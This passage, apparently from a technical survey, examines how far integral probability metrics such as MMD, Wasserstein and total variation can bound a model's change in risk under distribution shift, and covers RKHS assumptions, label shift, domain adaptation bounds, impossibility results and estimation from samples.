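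The running example's loss, g(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2), is the kernel centred at 1, so its norm is 1 and the bound is 0.217. The true risk change is 0.114, so the cosine is 0.52 and the angle is about 58 degrees. The bound is loose only because it replaces this cosine with 1. The witness function is negative to the left of 0.25, with a minimum of −0.69 near x = −1.2, and positive to the right, with a maximum of 0.69 near x = 1.7. Most of g lies over the positive part, but some of it extends over the negative part. A loss would reach the bound only if it had the same shape as the witness function, apart from scale and an added constant.

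If the peak of the loss moves from 1 to 0.25, halfway between the means of P and Q, the inputs that shift toward the peak exactly balance those that shift away from it, and the risk is 0.696 both before and after the shift. The cosine is 0, but the bound remains 0.217 because the norm of g is still 1 and the inputs are the same as before. If the peak is at −1, the same shift lowers the risk by 0.148, and the bound is again 0.217. An operator who knows only the norm and the MMD therefore cannot tell whether a shift raises the risk, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

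For the original loss, the MMD bound falls between total variation (0.197) and Wasserstein (0.303). With a standard deviation of 0.1, the MMD bound is 0.478, which is looser than Wasserstein (still 0.303) but much tighter than total variation (0.988). The MMD can handle separated distributions because inputs half a kernel width apart still count as similar.

Kanagawa and colleagues also interpret the MMD as an average rather than a worst case. If the expected loss is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, the losses at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and k(x, x′) is the covariance between the losses at x and x′. The root-mean-square change in risk over these functions then equals the MMD exactly. In the running example, if the loss at each input has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the root-mean-square change is half of 0.217, or 0.109. This is a typical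 change under an assumed prior, not a guarantee for a particular model. The random functions are too rough to belong to the Gaussian kernel's RKHS, so the norm bound does not apply to them.

### When the loss is outside the space

Every function in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel is continuous, so the RKHS excludes an expected error rate that jumps at the decision boundary. It also excludes many continuous losses, because its members are analytic (*A comparison study of supervised learning techniques*, 2024), which means that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. A loss that is exactly zero over some range of inputs and positive elsewhere therefore cannot be analytic. ReLU networks have piecewise linear outputs, so their losses generally have kinks and are not analytic either.

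Other kernels are less restrictive, but mainly when the input has few dimensions. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), allows a loss with kinks when the input has one dimension, because functions in its space need only a square-integrable first derivative. In d dimensions they need (d + 1)/2 such derivatives, which is about ten for 20 inputs. A loss with a kink along a line or surface does not meet this requirement when d is 2 or more.

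Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, call this kind of membership assumption impossible to verify and "almost certainly violated in practice". Some evidence is available for kernels of finite smoothness. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) uses the fact that a function's smoothness, relative to the kernel, corresponds one-to-one with the rate at which kernel approximations improve as the sample points become denser. A slow rate suggests that the function is outside the space. But the rate describes a limit that no finite sample reaches, and individual recorded losses also contain label noise.

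The bound can be repaired if g is close to a member of the space. Suppose that some function h has a norm of at most B and is within η of g at every input. Then

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ |E_Q[g] − E_Q[h]| + |E_Q[h] − E_P[h]| + |E_P[h] − E_P[g]|

≤ η + B · MMD(P,Q) + η

= B · MMD(P,Q) + 2η.

Gretton and colleagues use the same three-way split to prove that, when the kernel is universal, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A kernel is universal if its functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region arbitrarily well. The Gaussian kernel is universal, so η can be made arbitrarily small for a continuous loss on such a region, but a smaller η can require a larger B.

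Yu and Szepesvári collect results on this trade-off. For a Gaussian kernel and a loss with only a limited number of derivatives, η shrinks no faster than some power of 1/log B. If η = 1/log B, for example, an approximation within 0.1 needs a norm of about 22,000, and one within 0.05 needs about 485 million, because halving η squares B. With an MMD of 0.01, a norm of 22,000 would give a bound of about 220, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

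If the loss has a jump of height J, η is at least J/2, because a continuous function cannot be closer than J/2 to the loss on both sides of the jump. The 2η term in the repaired bound is therefore at least J. For example, if a classifier's expected error jumps from 10% to 90% at some point on its decision boundary, the repaired bound is at least 0.8, however small the MMD.

A less strict version requires h to be close to g only on average, not everywhere. It replaces 2η with E_P|g − h| + E_Q|g − h|, which can be small if few inputs lie near the jump. Suppose that in the running example the model is always wrong for inputs between 1 and 3 and always right elsewhere. Its error rate rises from 15.7% to 30.2%, a change of 0.145. With a Laplace kernel of width 1, the MMD is 0.183. If h replaces each jump with a straight ramp of width w, then ‖h‖² = 1 + 1/w − w/6.

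| Ramp width w | Norm B | B · MMD | Average approximation errors | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.248 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.312 | 0.077 | 0.389 |
| 0.1 | 3.31 | 0.606 | 0.015 | 0.621 |

Steeper ramps follow the true loss more closely but have larger norms. The best width, about 0.6, gives a bound of 0.385. Total variation gives a bound of 0.197 for the same model without assuming smoothness, so the kernel does not help here. The average version also requires bounding the error under Q, where there are no labels. Yu and Szepesvári bound it by assuming that the density ratio q(x)/p(x) has a known upper limit.

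*Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2020) uses an RKHS function of the input to approximate the shift rather than the loss. It trains models whose residuals, the differences between labels and predictions, depend as little as possible on the inputs. One of its guarantees covers deployment on a subset of the source inputs with source probability at least c. The function equal to 1 on the subset and 0 elsewhere must lie within δ of an RKHS function, and the bound contains the term 2δ/c times the source risk. The jump from 0 to 1 again weakens the bound, because δ is at least 0.5 unless a gap in the input space separates the subset from the rest. When δ is at least 0.5, this term alone is at least the source risk divided by c, which already bounds the risk on the subset for any non-negative loss.

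### Choosing the width

Changing the kernel's width changes both the MMD and the norm of g. For the running example's original loss, which peaks at 1, a Gaussian kernel gives the following values.

| Width σ | Norm of g | MMD | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 0.092 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 1.3 | 1.18 | 0.212 | 0.250 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 | 0.209 | 0.395 |
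| 2 | infinite | 0.183 | none |

The MMD is smaller at a kernel width of 2 than at 1, but it no longer gives a bound, because the loss is too narrow to belong to the wider kernel's function space.

Wide kernels miss fine changes. Suppose every source input is at 0, and in deployment half of them are at −1 and half at 1. The MMD is 0.595 with a width of 1 but only 0.009 with a width of 10, because the wide kernel treats all three points as almost identical and the mean has not moved. Yet the error rate of a model that is always right at 0 and always wrong at −1 and 1 would rise from 0% to 100%. The bound still holds, so any loss in the wide kernel's RKHS that takes these values must have a norm of at least 116. A small MMD from a wide kernel is therefore reassuring only if the loss is known to be very smooth.

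Narrower kernels allow rougher losses. A proof in *VINA* (2026), a paper on invertible neural networks, blurs a function g with a Gaussian to place it in the RKHS. With one input variable and a slope of at most L, blurring with a standard deviation of σ/√2 changes g by at most Lσ/√π. The squared norm of the blurred function is the integral of g² divided by σ√(2π). The integral must be finite, so the loss has to fall to zero outside the region where inputs occur. Halving the kernel width σ halves the limit on η and multiplies the norm by √2. With d input variables, halving the width multiplies the norm by 2^(d/2), which is 1,024 when d is 20.

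The MMD shrinks as the kernel narrows, which offsets the growth in the norm. For the loss in the table, the product approaches

√(∫ g(x)² dx) · √(∫ (q(x) − p(x))² dx) = 0.246.

Like total variation, this limit compares the two densities point by point and does not measure how far the inputs have moved. In a finite sample, a very narrow kernel also gives almost every pair of different inputs a similarity of 0.

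### Learned kernels and test power

A common rule, the median heuristic, sets the kernel width to the median distance between pairs of inputs. In the running example that is about 1, which suits the loss only by chance, because the rule uses no information about the loss. If the peak at 1 had a width of 0.5 instead of 1, the MMD would still be largest at a kernel width of about 1, but the loss would have an infinite norm there. When something is known about the target function, Yu and Szepesvári advise choosing the kernel that minimises its norm. Here that gives a width of 0.5, a norm of 1 and a bound of 0.190. The bound, which is the product of the norm and the MMD, keeps falling towards 0.174 as the kernel narrows further. The true risk change is 0.105.

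For images, developers usually apply the kernel to features extracted by a neural network, because similarity between raw pixels means little. Anjidani and colleagues use features from ResNet-50, a standard image network, and assume that the expected loss is a function in the resulting RKHS. Two images with the same features must then have the same expected loss. If the feature extractor discards a detail that affects the deployed model's errors, the assumption fails, and a shift in that detail could raise the risk while the MMD stays at zero.

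Developers can also train the features, usually to make a statistical test more powerful rather than to bound risk. Gretton and colleagues designed the MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The power of such a test is its probability of detecting a real difference. With large samples, power depends mainly on the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, so training a kernel for power means maximising this ratio. Because the ratio does not involve g, the training favours whichever difference is easiest to detect, whether or not the model's loss depends on it.

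Suppose a model receives two independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first shifts by 3 in deployment and has no effect on the loss. The second shifts by 0.1, and the loss depends on it through the bump centred at 1. With a kernel width of 1, a kernel on the first input gives an MMD of 0.947 and a very powerful test, but g is not in that kernel's RKHS. A kernel on the second input gives an MMD of 0.044. Since g has norm 1 in the second kernel's RKHS, 0.044 is also the bound on the risk change. The true change is 0.027.

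A kernel used for testing should be characteristic, meaning that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. Gaussian and Laplace kernels have this property. A polynomial kernel of degree two does not, because its MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance. A risk bound does not need this property. If g is a quadratic function of the input, the polynomial kernel's RKHS contains it, and any shift that leaves the MMD at zero also leaves the risk unchanged.

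The extreme case of this reasoning is the kernel k(x, x′) = g(x)g(x′), which produces the ideal class built from g alone. This kernel would be a poor general test because it cannot detect any change that leaves the average loss the same. Building it also requires g, and labelled source data provide only an estimate of g. If the estimate is within η of g at every input, the repaired bound applies with B = 1, and the risk changes by at most the MMD of the kernel built from the estimate, plus 2η.

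## What the bounds assume about labels

The total variation, Wasserstein and MMD bounds all rest on covariate shift. If p(y|x) changes, each input has two pointwise expected losses. Let g_P(x) be the average loss over the labels that x has under P, and g_Q(x) the average over the labels that it has under Q. Adding and subtracting E_Q[g_P] splits the risk change exactly:

R(Q) − R(P) = E_Q[g_Q] − E_P[g_P]

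= (E_Q[g_P] − E_P[g_P]) + E_Q[g_Q − g_P].

The bracket is the input part, the change in risk that the new inputs would have caused if each input had kept its old label probabilities. An IPM on the inputs bounds the size of this part by c · D_F(P,Q), where c is the loss constant of g_P. The last term is the label part, the average change in expected loss over the new inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the same split to diagnose why a model has become worse.

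No distance between unlabelled inputs limits how much a change in the labels can raise the risk. In a two-class task, if the inputs stay the same but every label flips, a model's error rate can rise from 5% to 95% while every IPM on the inputs is zero.

With two classes and the 0-or-1 loss, the expected error at an input changes by exactly as much as the probability of label 1 there. Therefore

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ TV(P,Q) + E_Q|q(1|x) − p(1|x)|,

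where TV is the total variation between the inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound of this form, although theirs uses twice the total variation. They expect the label term to be small in practice. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this, and Breitholtz and Johansson describe covariate shift as a strong assumption that no statistical test can verify. An operator has to justify it from knowledge of how the data arise.

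### Smooth models and abrupt labels

The Wasserstein bound needs more than covariate shift, because its loss constant L is the steepest slope of g, and g depends on the labels as well as the model. For example, suppose the true label is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, both before and after the shift, and the model always predicts 0. All validation inputs are at −0.01 and all deployment inputs are at 0.01. Covariate shift holds and W1 is only 0.02, but the error rate rises from 0% to 100%.

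With the label held fixed, this model's loss is the same at every input, so its slope is zero. Using this slope in the bound would wrongly limit the change in risk to 0 × 0.02 = 0. The correct L is infinite because g jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between the labels. Total variation still gives a valid bound of 100%.

The proof of the Wasserstein bound by Anjidani and colleagues overlooks this distinction. They assume that, for each fixed label y, the loss changes by at most L_x per unit of distance in x. They then conclude that g has the same Lipschitz constant, because averaging over the labels preserves it. That would be true if the weights in the average were fixed, but the weights are the label probabilities p(y|x), which vary with x. The full difference is

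g(x) − g(x′) = Σ_y p(y|x) · [ℓ(x,y) − ℓ(x′,y)] + Σ_y [p(y|x) − p(y|x′)] · ℓ(x′,y).

Their assumption limits the first sum to L_x · ‖x − x′‖, but their proof leaves out the other sum. To repair it, suppose that the loss lies between 0 and M, and that the total variation between the label distributions at x and x′ is at most K · ‖x − x′‖. The omitted sum is then at most M · K · ‖x − x′‖, and the bound becomes

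|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ (L_x + M · K) · W1(P,Q).

K is a property of the task rather than the network, so it cannot be estimated from the network's gradients. Anjidani and colleagues estimate L_x from gradients computed with each example's label held fixed, and for the constant classifier these gradients are all zero. In their MMD version, they avoid the error by assuming directly that g belongs to the RKHS. For a constant classifier with two classes, this amounts to assuming that the label probability belongs to the RKHS, up to an additive constant.

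The smaller constant L_x is correct if labels travel with the inputs. Suppose that a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high. Each patient gets a new reading but has the same illness as before. If T is the map from old readings to new ones, every comparison is between two inputs with the same label, so

|R(Q) − R(P)| = |E_P[ℓ(T(x),y) − ℓ(x,y)]| ≤ L_x · E_P[‖T(x) − x‖].

Strictly speaking, this is concept shift, because a reading of 38 °C now comes from patients whose temperature is 36 °C. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) analyses this kind of shift and gives sensor drift and thermal noise as examples. The new hospital scanners that motivate Anjidani and colleagues may fit concept shift better than covariate shift, since a scanner alters the image and not the disease.

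The right-hand side equals L_x · W1 only if T turns P into Q by moving inputs the smallest possible average distance, as Lee and Raginsky require. Suppose instead that a technician reconnects a sensor with its polarity reversed, so that T(x) = −x. If the readings follow N(0,1), their distribution does not change. W1 is therefore zero, because the plan that minimizes the distance leaves every input in place, even though T moves almost every input. A model that predicts the label from the sign of the reading, with a 5% error rate at every reading, now has a 95% error rate.

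### The joint error of the best classifier

Domain adaptation means training a model on labelled source data so that it performs well on a deployment distribution with few or no labels. For example, a spam filter trained on existing users' email may have to filter a new user's email. The standard theory does not require covariate shift. It compares the model with another classifier instead of with the true labels.

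Let H be a class of classifiers that includes the deployed model h. An operator can find where two classifiers disagree without any labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues measure a shift by the largest change in the probability of disagreement:

D_H(P,Q) = sup |P(h₁ ≠ h₂) − Q(h₁ ≠ h₂)|, over all h₁ and h₂ in H.

D_H is an IPM over functions equal to 1 where two classifiers in H disagree and 0 elsewhere. The original definition is twice as large, and the bound halves it. D_H is never larger than total variation, which is taken over all events. Unlike total variation, it can be estimated from finite samples of any distribution, provided that H is not too complex. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the idea to arbitrary loss functions.

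Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of error rates under P and Q, and let λ be that sum. Writing err_P(h) for the error rate of h under P,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*)

≤ err_Q(h*) + P(h ≠ h*) + D_H(P,Q)

≤ err_Q(h*) + err_P(h*) + err_P(h) + D_H(P,Q)

= err_P(h) + D_H(P,Q) + λ.

The first line holds because whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The second uses the definition of D_H. The third holds because whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

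Everything in this bound except λ can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled deployment inputs. When all the labels flip and the inputs stay the same, each classifier's source and deployment error rates add up to 100%, so λ is 1. For the model with a 5% error rate at validation, the bound is then 105%, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Estimating λ requires labels from deployment because it includes err_Q(h*). Assuming λ is small means assuming that some classifier in H works well on both distributions. This is often plausible; for example, people largely agree on what counts as spam. Of the 25 domain adaptation bounds that Breitholtz and Johansson survey, 22 contain a term that cannot be estimated without deployment labels. They add that reweighting source examples could in principle approximate λ if covariate shift holds and every deployment input could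 also have occurred at validation. Obtaining an upper limit on λ, however, would require solving a problem equivalent to the original one.

If H contains every possible classifier, any event can be the region where two classifiers disagree, so D_H equals total variation. If covariate shift also holds and the input fully determines the label, λ is zero and the bound reduces to the total variation bound. A smaller H can reduce the distance, but λ grows if none of its classifiers has low error on both distributions.

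### Wasserstein versions

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replace D_H with a Wasserstein distance. Their classifiers have outputs between 0 and 1 with a slope of at most K. The difference |h − h*| then has a slope of at most 2K, and the same argument gives

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + 2K · W1(P,Q) + λ.

The bounds assume that both distributions share one labelling function, but λ remains because this function may be too steep to belong to H. In the constant-classifier example, a function with slope at most K can rise by at most 0.02K between the two inputs, so λ is at least 1 − 0.02K. The Wasserstein term is 0.04K. Their sum is at least 1 for every K, so the bound is valid but vacuous. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) derives a similar result without restricting the task to two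 classes.

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) considers losses in an RKHS and uses the distance the kernel induces between inputs as the transport cost. The proof first bounds the difference in error by the MMD, then shows that the MMD is at most this Wasserstein distance. An MMD bound under the same assumptions is therefore at least as tight as the Wasserstein bound.

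Redko and colleagues also warn that reducing the distance can increase λ. Many domain adaptation methods transform the data so that source and deployment inputs look alike. In the worst case, such a method could place positive source examples on top of negative deployment examples. The distance would then be small, but no classifier could suit both distributions. They therefore consider it unreasonable to assume in practice that transport preserves labels. Lee and Raginsky make this assumption.

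Experiments suggest that the worst case is not typical. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether Amazon reviews of one type of product were positive, then tested them on reviews of another type. Aligning the features of the two types raised average accuracy from 77.8% to 82.4%, and accuracy improved in all 12 pairings of product types. Even so, a small distance between features that developers trained to look alike should give an operator little reassurance.

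### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even a better method could not do without the assumption that λ is small. The result rests on a simple construction, in which 1,000 points lie on a line at intervals of 0.001, alternating between deployment inputs and validation inputs. All the validation inputs have the label 0 and all the deployment inputs have the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, so no input's label differs between them.

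The two input distributions are almost indistinguishable by distance, with a W1 of 0.001. Let H consist of classifiers that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, so that any two of them disagree on an interval. An interval can contain at most one more point from one set than from the other, and each set has 500 points, so D_H is 0.002. Yet a model that always predicts 0 goes from an error rate of 0% to 100%. The best joint error, λ, is 0.998, so the bound is 0 + 0.002 + 0.998 = 1, which equals the model's error after the shift. The two sets share no inputs, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that each distribution could give a tiny probability to the other's points without changing the outcome.

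To extend this to every learning method, they consider two possible worlds. Both have the same inputs and validation labels, but the deployment labels are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. The data available to the method are identical in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier in each. That classifier's deployment error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, however large the samples are.

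The argument also applies to monitoring. The model that always predicts 0 has a deployment error rate of 0% in one world and 100% in the other. A monitor without deployment labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it cannot give an upper limit below 100% that is valid in both.

A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are also not enough if the distance is large. Guarantees of this kind therefore need both a small distance and a small λ, even under covariate shift.

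Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show how much can depend on an assumption that cannot be checked from the data. Suppose that source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold classifier on the source data predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it. If covariate shift holds, the deployment labels are all 1, and reweighting the source data to resemble the deployment inputs reduces the classifier's error rate in deployment from 100% to 0%. If the deployment labels are all 0 instead, the same reweighting raises the error rate from 0% to 100%.

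These are worst cases, and real labels rarely alternate as finely as the inputs, but a bound still needs an assumption that excludes such cases. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under covariate shift, guarantees require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, agree that no bound is possible without assumptions, and argue for assumptions simple enough that a user can foresee when they will fail.

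### Distances on inputs and labels together

A distance can register a change in labels if it compares labelled examples. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, define the cost of moving one labelled example to another as a weighted distance between the inputs plus a penalty for the difference between the labels. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and M and has slope at most L_x for each fixed label. Then

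|ℓ(x′,y′) − ℓ(x,y)| ≤ L_x · ‖x′ − x‖ + M · 1[y′ ≠ y],

where the last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the cheapest plan for this cost gives a bound on the risk change that holds for any shift, without covariate shift or smooth label probabilities. For the constant classifier, L_x is 0 and M is 1, and every example changes its label, so the bound is the true change of 100%.

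The finite penalty also makes the bound usable when class proportions change, unlike the infinite penalty in the certificates for recoloured photographs. In the pneumonia example, if the share of sick patients rises from 0.1% to 5%, a plan has to change the labels of at least 4.9% of the examples. With M = 1, this adds 4.9 percentage points to the bound, plus a term for moving those patients' X-rays.

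The joint distance requires deployment labels, and an operator with enough of them can measure the risk directly. Courty and colleagues replace each missing label with the model's own prediction. The distance then measures how well the predictions on deployment inputs match the labels of the source examples paired with them. Their bound on deployment error consists of this distance, sampling terms, the joint error of the best suitable classifier and a term for abrupt changes in labels. The joint error plays the same role as λ and is just as hard to estimate.

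The term for abrupt changes relaxes the requirement that labels vary smoothly. For a slope s, let φ(s) be an upper limit on the probability that a source input and its paired deployment input have labels that differ by more than s times the distance between the inputs. A few pairs may then lie on opposite sides of a sharp change in label, and the bound grows with their probability instead of becoming infinite.

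Lee and Raginsky obtain a guarantee without a joint-error term. They prove that if the optimal transport map between the input distributions is invertible and each input keeps its label under the map, the distance between the joint distributions equals the distance between the input distributions. Unlabelled inputs are then enough to estimate it. This assumption about the map takes the place of λ in the other bounds, and it can fail, as it does for the sensor with reversed polarity.

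### Attributing a drop in performance

Once some deployment labels arrive, an operator can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from the inputs and how much from the labels. The estimate depends on which change is considered first. In the running example, suppose the inputs move from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) and the labels also change, moving the peak of the expected loss from 1 to 0.5. The risk rises by 0.156, from 0.551 to 0.707. Whichever change is considered first accounts for 0.114 of the rise, and the other accounts for 0.043.

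There is also a practical obstacle. The input part, E_Q[g_P] − E_P[g_P], requires the old expected loss at the new inputs, and validation data give no information about it where no validation inputs occurred. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the labels only on inputs that are common in both distributions. They define a shared distribution S with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is small wherever either density is small. The risk change is then

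R(Q) − R(P) = (E_S[g_P] − E_P[g_P]) + E_S[g_Q − g_P] + (E_Q[g_Q] − E_S[g_Q]).

The middle term is the effect of the labels, and the two brackets are effects of the inputs. A large value in the left-hand bracket means that familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, and reweighting the training data may help. A large value in the right-hand bracket means that the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent at validation, so the developers may need to collect and label more of them. If the middle term is large, they may need new labels or additional input variables. In the running example, the left-hand bracket is 0.070, the middle term is 0.085 and the right-hand bracket is 0.001.

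Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a classifier to distinguish validation inputs from deployment inputs, then using its outputs to reweight both samples to resemble S. The method needs deployment labels, but only enough to evaluate a model rather than train one. In their example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could arise because Maryland has more people whose employment is hard to predict, or because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of being employed in the two states.

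Later work divides the drop more finely. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) splits the input and label effects among individual variables using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for subgroups in which either effect is large, because a small average drop can conceal a large one for some people. A domain expert first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter. The method then tests whether a shift in a few variables can explain the drop in each subgroup it finds.

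## Estimating the distance and the loss constant from data

An operator knows P and Q only through a sample of n validation inputs and a sample of m deployment inputs. The usual estimate of the IPM between P and Q is the IPM between the samples' empirical distributions, which assign probability 1/n to each validation input and 1/m to each deployment input.

### Computing the Wasserstein distance

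Between two samples, a transport plan is a table of numbers. The entry γᵢⱼ is the amount of probability that moves from validation input xᵢ to deployment input x′ⱼ. Reygner and Touboul (2020), in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion*, write out the problem of finding the cheapest table:

minimise Σ γᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖, where γᵢⱼ ≥ 0, each row adds up to 1/n and each column to 1/m.

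Computing the Wasserstein-1 distance between two samples is a linear program, so standard software solves it exactly. Sriperumbudur and colleagues solve the dual version, which has one unknown value per input and requires that no two values differ by more than the distance between their inputs. With a single input variable, neither program is necessary. If the samples are the same size, sorting both and pairing their values in order gives an optimal transport plan.

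With more variables, the computation grows quickly. Two samples of 10,000 points give a table with 100 million entries. If both samples have n points, the problem becomes one of matching pairs, and a standard exact algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n³, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long.

The Sinkhorn algorithm is a faster approximation. It adds a penalty, with strength τ, that favours plans that spread each input's probability over many destinations. The best plan then has the form

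γᵢⱼ = uᵢ · exp(−‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖/τ) · vⱼ,

and the algorithm finds the factors u and v by rescaling the rows to their required totals, then the columns, and repeating until both fit. One round takes about n·m steps. A smaller τ gives a more accurate answer but needs more rounds.

The Sinkhorn plan's transport cost is at least W1, so using it in place of W1 can only loosen a risk bound. This cost is positive even when the two samples are identical, because the penalty moves inputs that could have stayed in place. The debiased version corrects this by subtracting half of each sample's penalised cost against itself. Anjidani and colleagues use the debiased version in place of W1, but it can be smaller than W1. As τ grows, it approaches the average distance between an input from P and one from Q, minus half the average distance within each distribution. In the running example, where P is N(0,1) and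 Q is N(0.5,1), that limit is 0.070, while W1 is 0.5. Multiplying 0.070 by the loss's steepest slope of 0.607 gives a bound of 0.042 on the change in risk, but the true change is 0.114.

Another shortcut is to train a neural network as a critic, a function chosen to make the gap between the two samples as large as possible. Training finds one function in the class, but not necessarily the best one. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that approximating a distance defined as a supremum over neural networks therefore gives a lower bound, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound.

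### Computing the maximum mean discrepancy

The squared MMD consists of three averages of kernel values, and an operator can compute them directly. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate:

(average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over pairs with i ≠ j) + (average of k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) over pairs with i ≠ j) − 2 · (average of k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) over all pairs).

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) explains that the biased estimate also includes each input's similarity to itself. For a Gaussian kernel, these terms equal 1, which is more than the similarity of two different inputs, so they raise the estimate. In the running example, when two samples of size n both come from P, the true MMD is zero, but the biased estimate of its square averages 0.845/n. The unbiased estimate averages zero, so it is often negative, and a negative estimate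 has no real square root to use in a risk bound.

Both estimates take about n² steps. *B-tests* (2013) describes an alternative that takes only about n steps because it averages over separate pairs of inputs, but it leaves out most of the comparisons that the data allow. The paper's own method splits the data into blocks and computes the full estimate within each. Even with moderate block sizes, this method can detect differences far more reliably than the n-step estimate, with little extra computation.

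### Why two samples from one distribution look different

Suppose that nothing has shifted and both samples come from P. Their inputs still don't coincide, so any plan has to move them, and W1 between the samples is positive. This holds on average for any IPM. Writing Pₙ and Qₘ for the two samples,

D_F(P,Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ E[ sup |E_Pₙ[f] − E_Qₘ[f]| ] = E[D_F(Pₙ,Qₘ)].

The inequality holds because the supremum on the right is taken separately for each pair of samples, so f can fit sampling noise as well as the real shift.

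How much this inflates W1 depends on the number of input dimensions, d. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that when d is above 2, the average distance between a sample and its own distribution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d) if extreme inputs are rare enough. For evenly spread inputs, it shrinks no faster. They explain this by cutting the input space into about n small cubes, each with a side proportional to n^(−1/d). By chance, many cubes contain no sample point (about 37% if there are exactly n cubes). The probability assigned to an empty cube must be moved there over a distance comparable to the cube's side. Halving the side takes 2^d times as many cubes and therefore 2^d times as much data, which is about a million times as much in 20 dimensions.

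In one dimension the rate is n^(−1/2), and in two it is the same apart from a logarithmic factor. No faster rate is possible in general. Fournier and Guillin give the example of a distribution with half its probability at each of two points. A sample will rarely split exactly in half, and the surplus must be moved the full distance from one point to the other.

The MMD has the rate n^(−1/2) in every dimension, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes in comparing the two distances. The reason is that a sample's mean embedding is an average of n independent bumps, and the error of an average shrinks in the same way whatever space its terms live in. For one sample,

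E‖μ_Pₙ − μ_P‖² = (E[k(x,x)] − E[k(x,x′)])/n,

where x and x′ are independent inputs from P. If the kernel never exceeds K, the right-hand side is at most K/n, and d does not appear. Halving the error takes four times the data.

The table shows typical distances between two samples of equal size from the same distribution. The normal inputs follow N(0,1), the MMD uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1, and the 20 uniform inputs each lie between 0 and 1.

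| Inputs in each sample | W1, one normal input | MMD, one normal input | W1, 20 uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.092 | at least 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.0092 | at least 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | at least 0.57 |

The last column follows from Reygner and Touboul's result that W1 is at least the average distance from a deployment input to its nearest validation input, however the validation inputs are weighted. In the 20-dimensional unit cube, balls around 10,000 validation inputs would need a radius of at least about 0.73 to cover half the volume. The nearest validation input is therefore usually far away, given that two random points in the cube are about 1.8 apart on average. For a loss with slope 1, the estimated bound would allow a risk change of 0.72 even with no shift.

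### From an estimate to an upper limit

To state a guarantee, an operator needs an upper bound that the true distance exceeds only with a small probability δ. Anjidani and colleagues use the triangle inequality, by which the true W1 is at most the distance between the samples plus each sample's distance from its own distribution. They therefore add two correction terms, which shrink at the slow rate n^(−1/d) and have constants that depend on the unknown distributions. Explicit constants, where they are known, are huge. In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) prove an upper bound of C · n^(−1/d) for inputs at most 1 apart, and in 20 dimensions C is about 54. Because the distance between such distributions can never exceed 1, this bound is uninformative until n exceeds 10³⁴.

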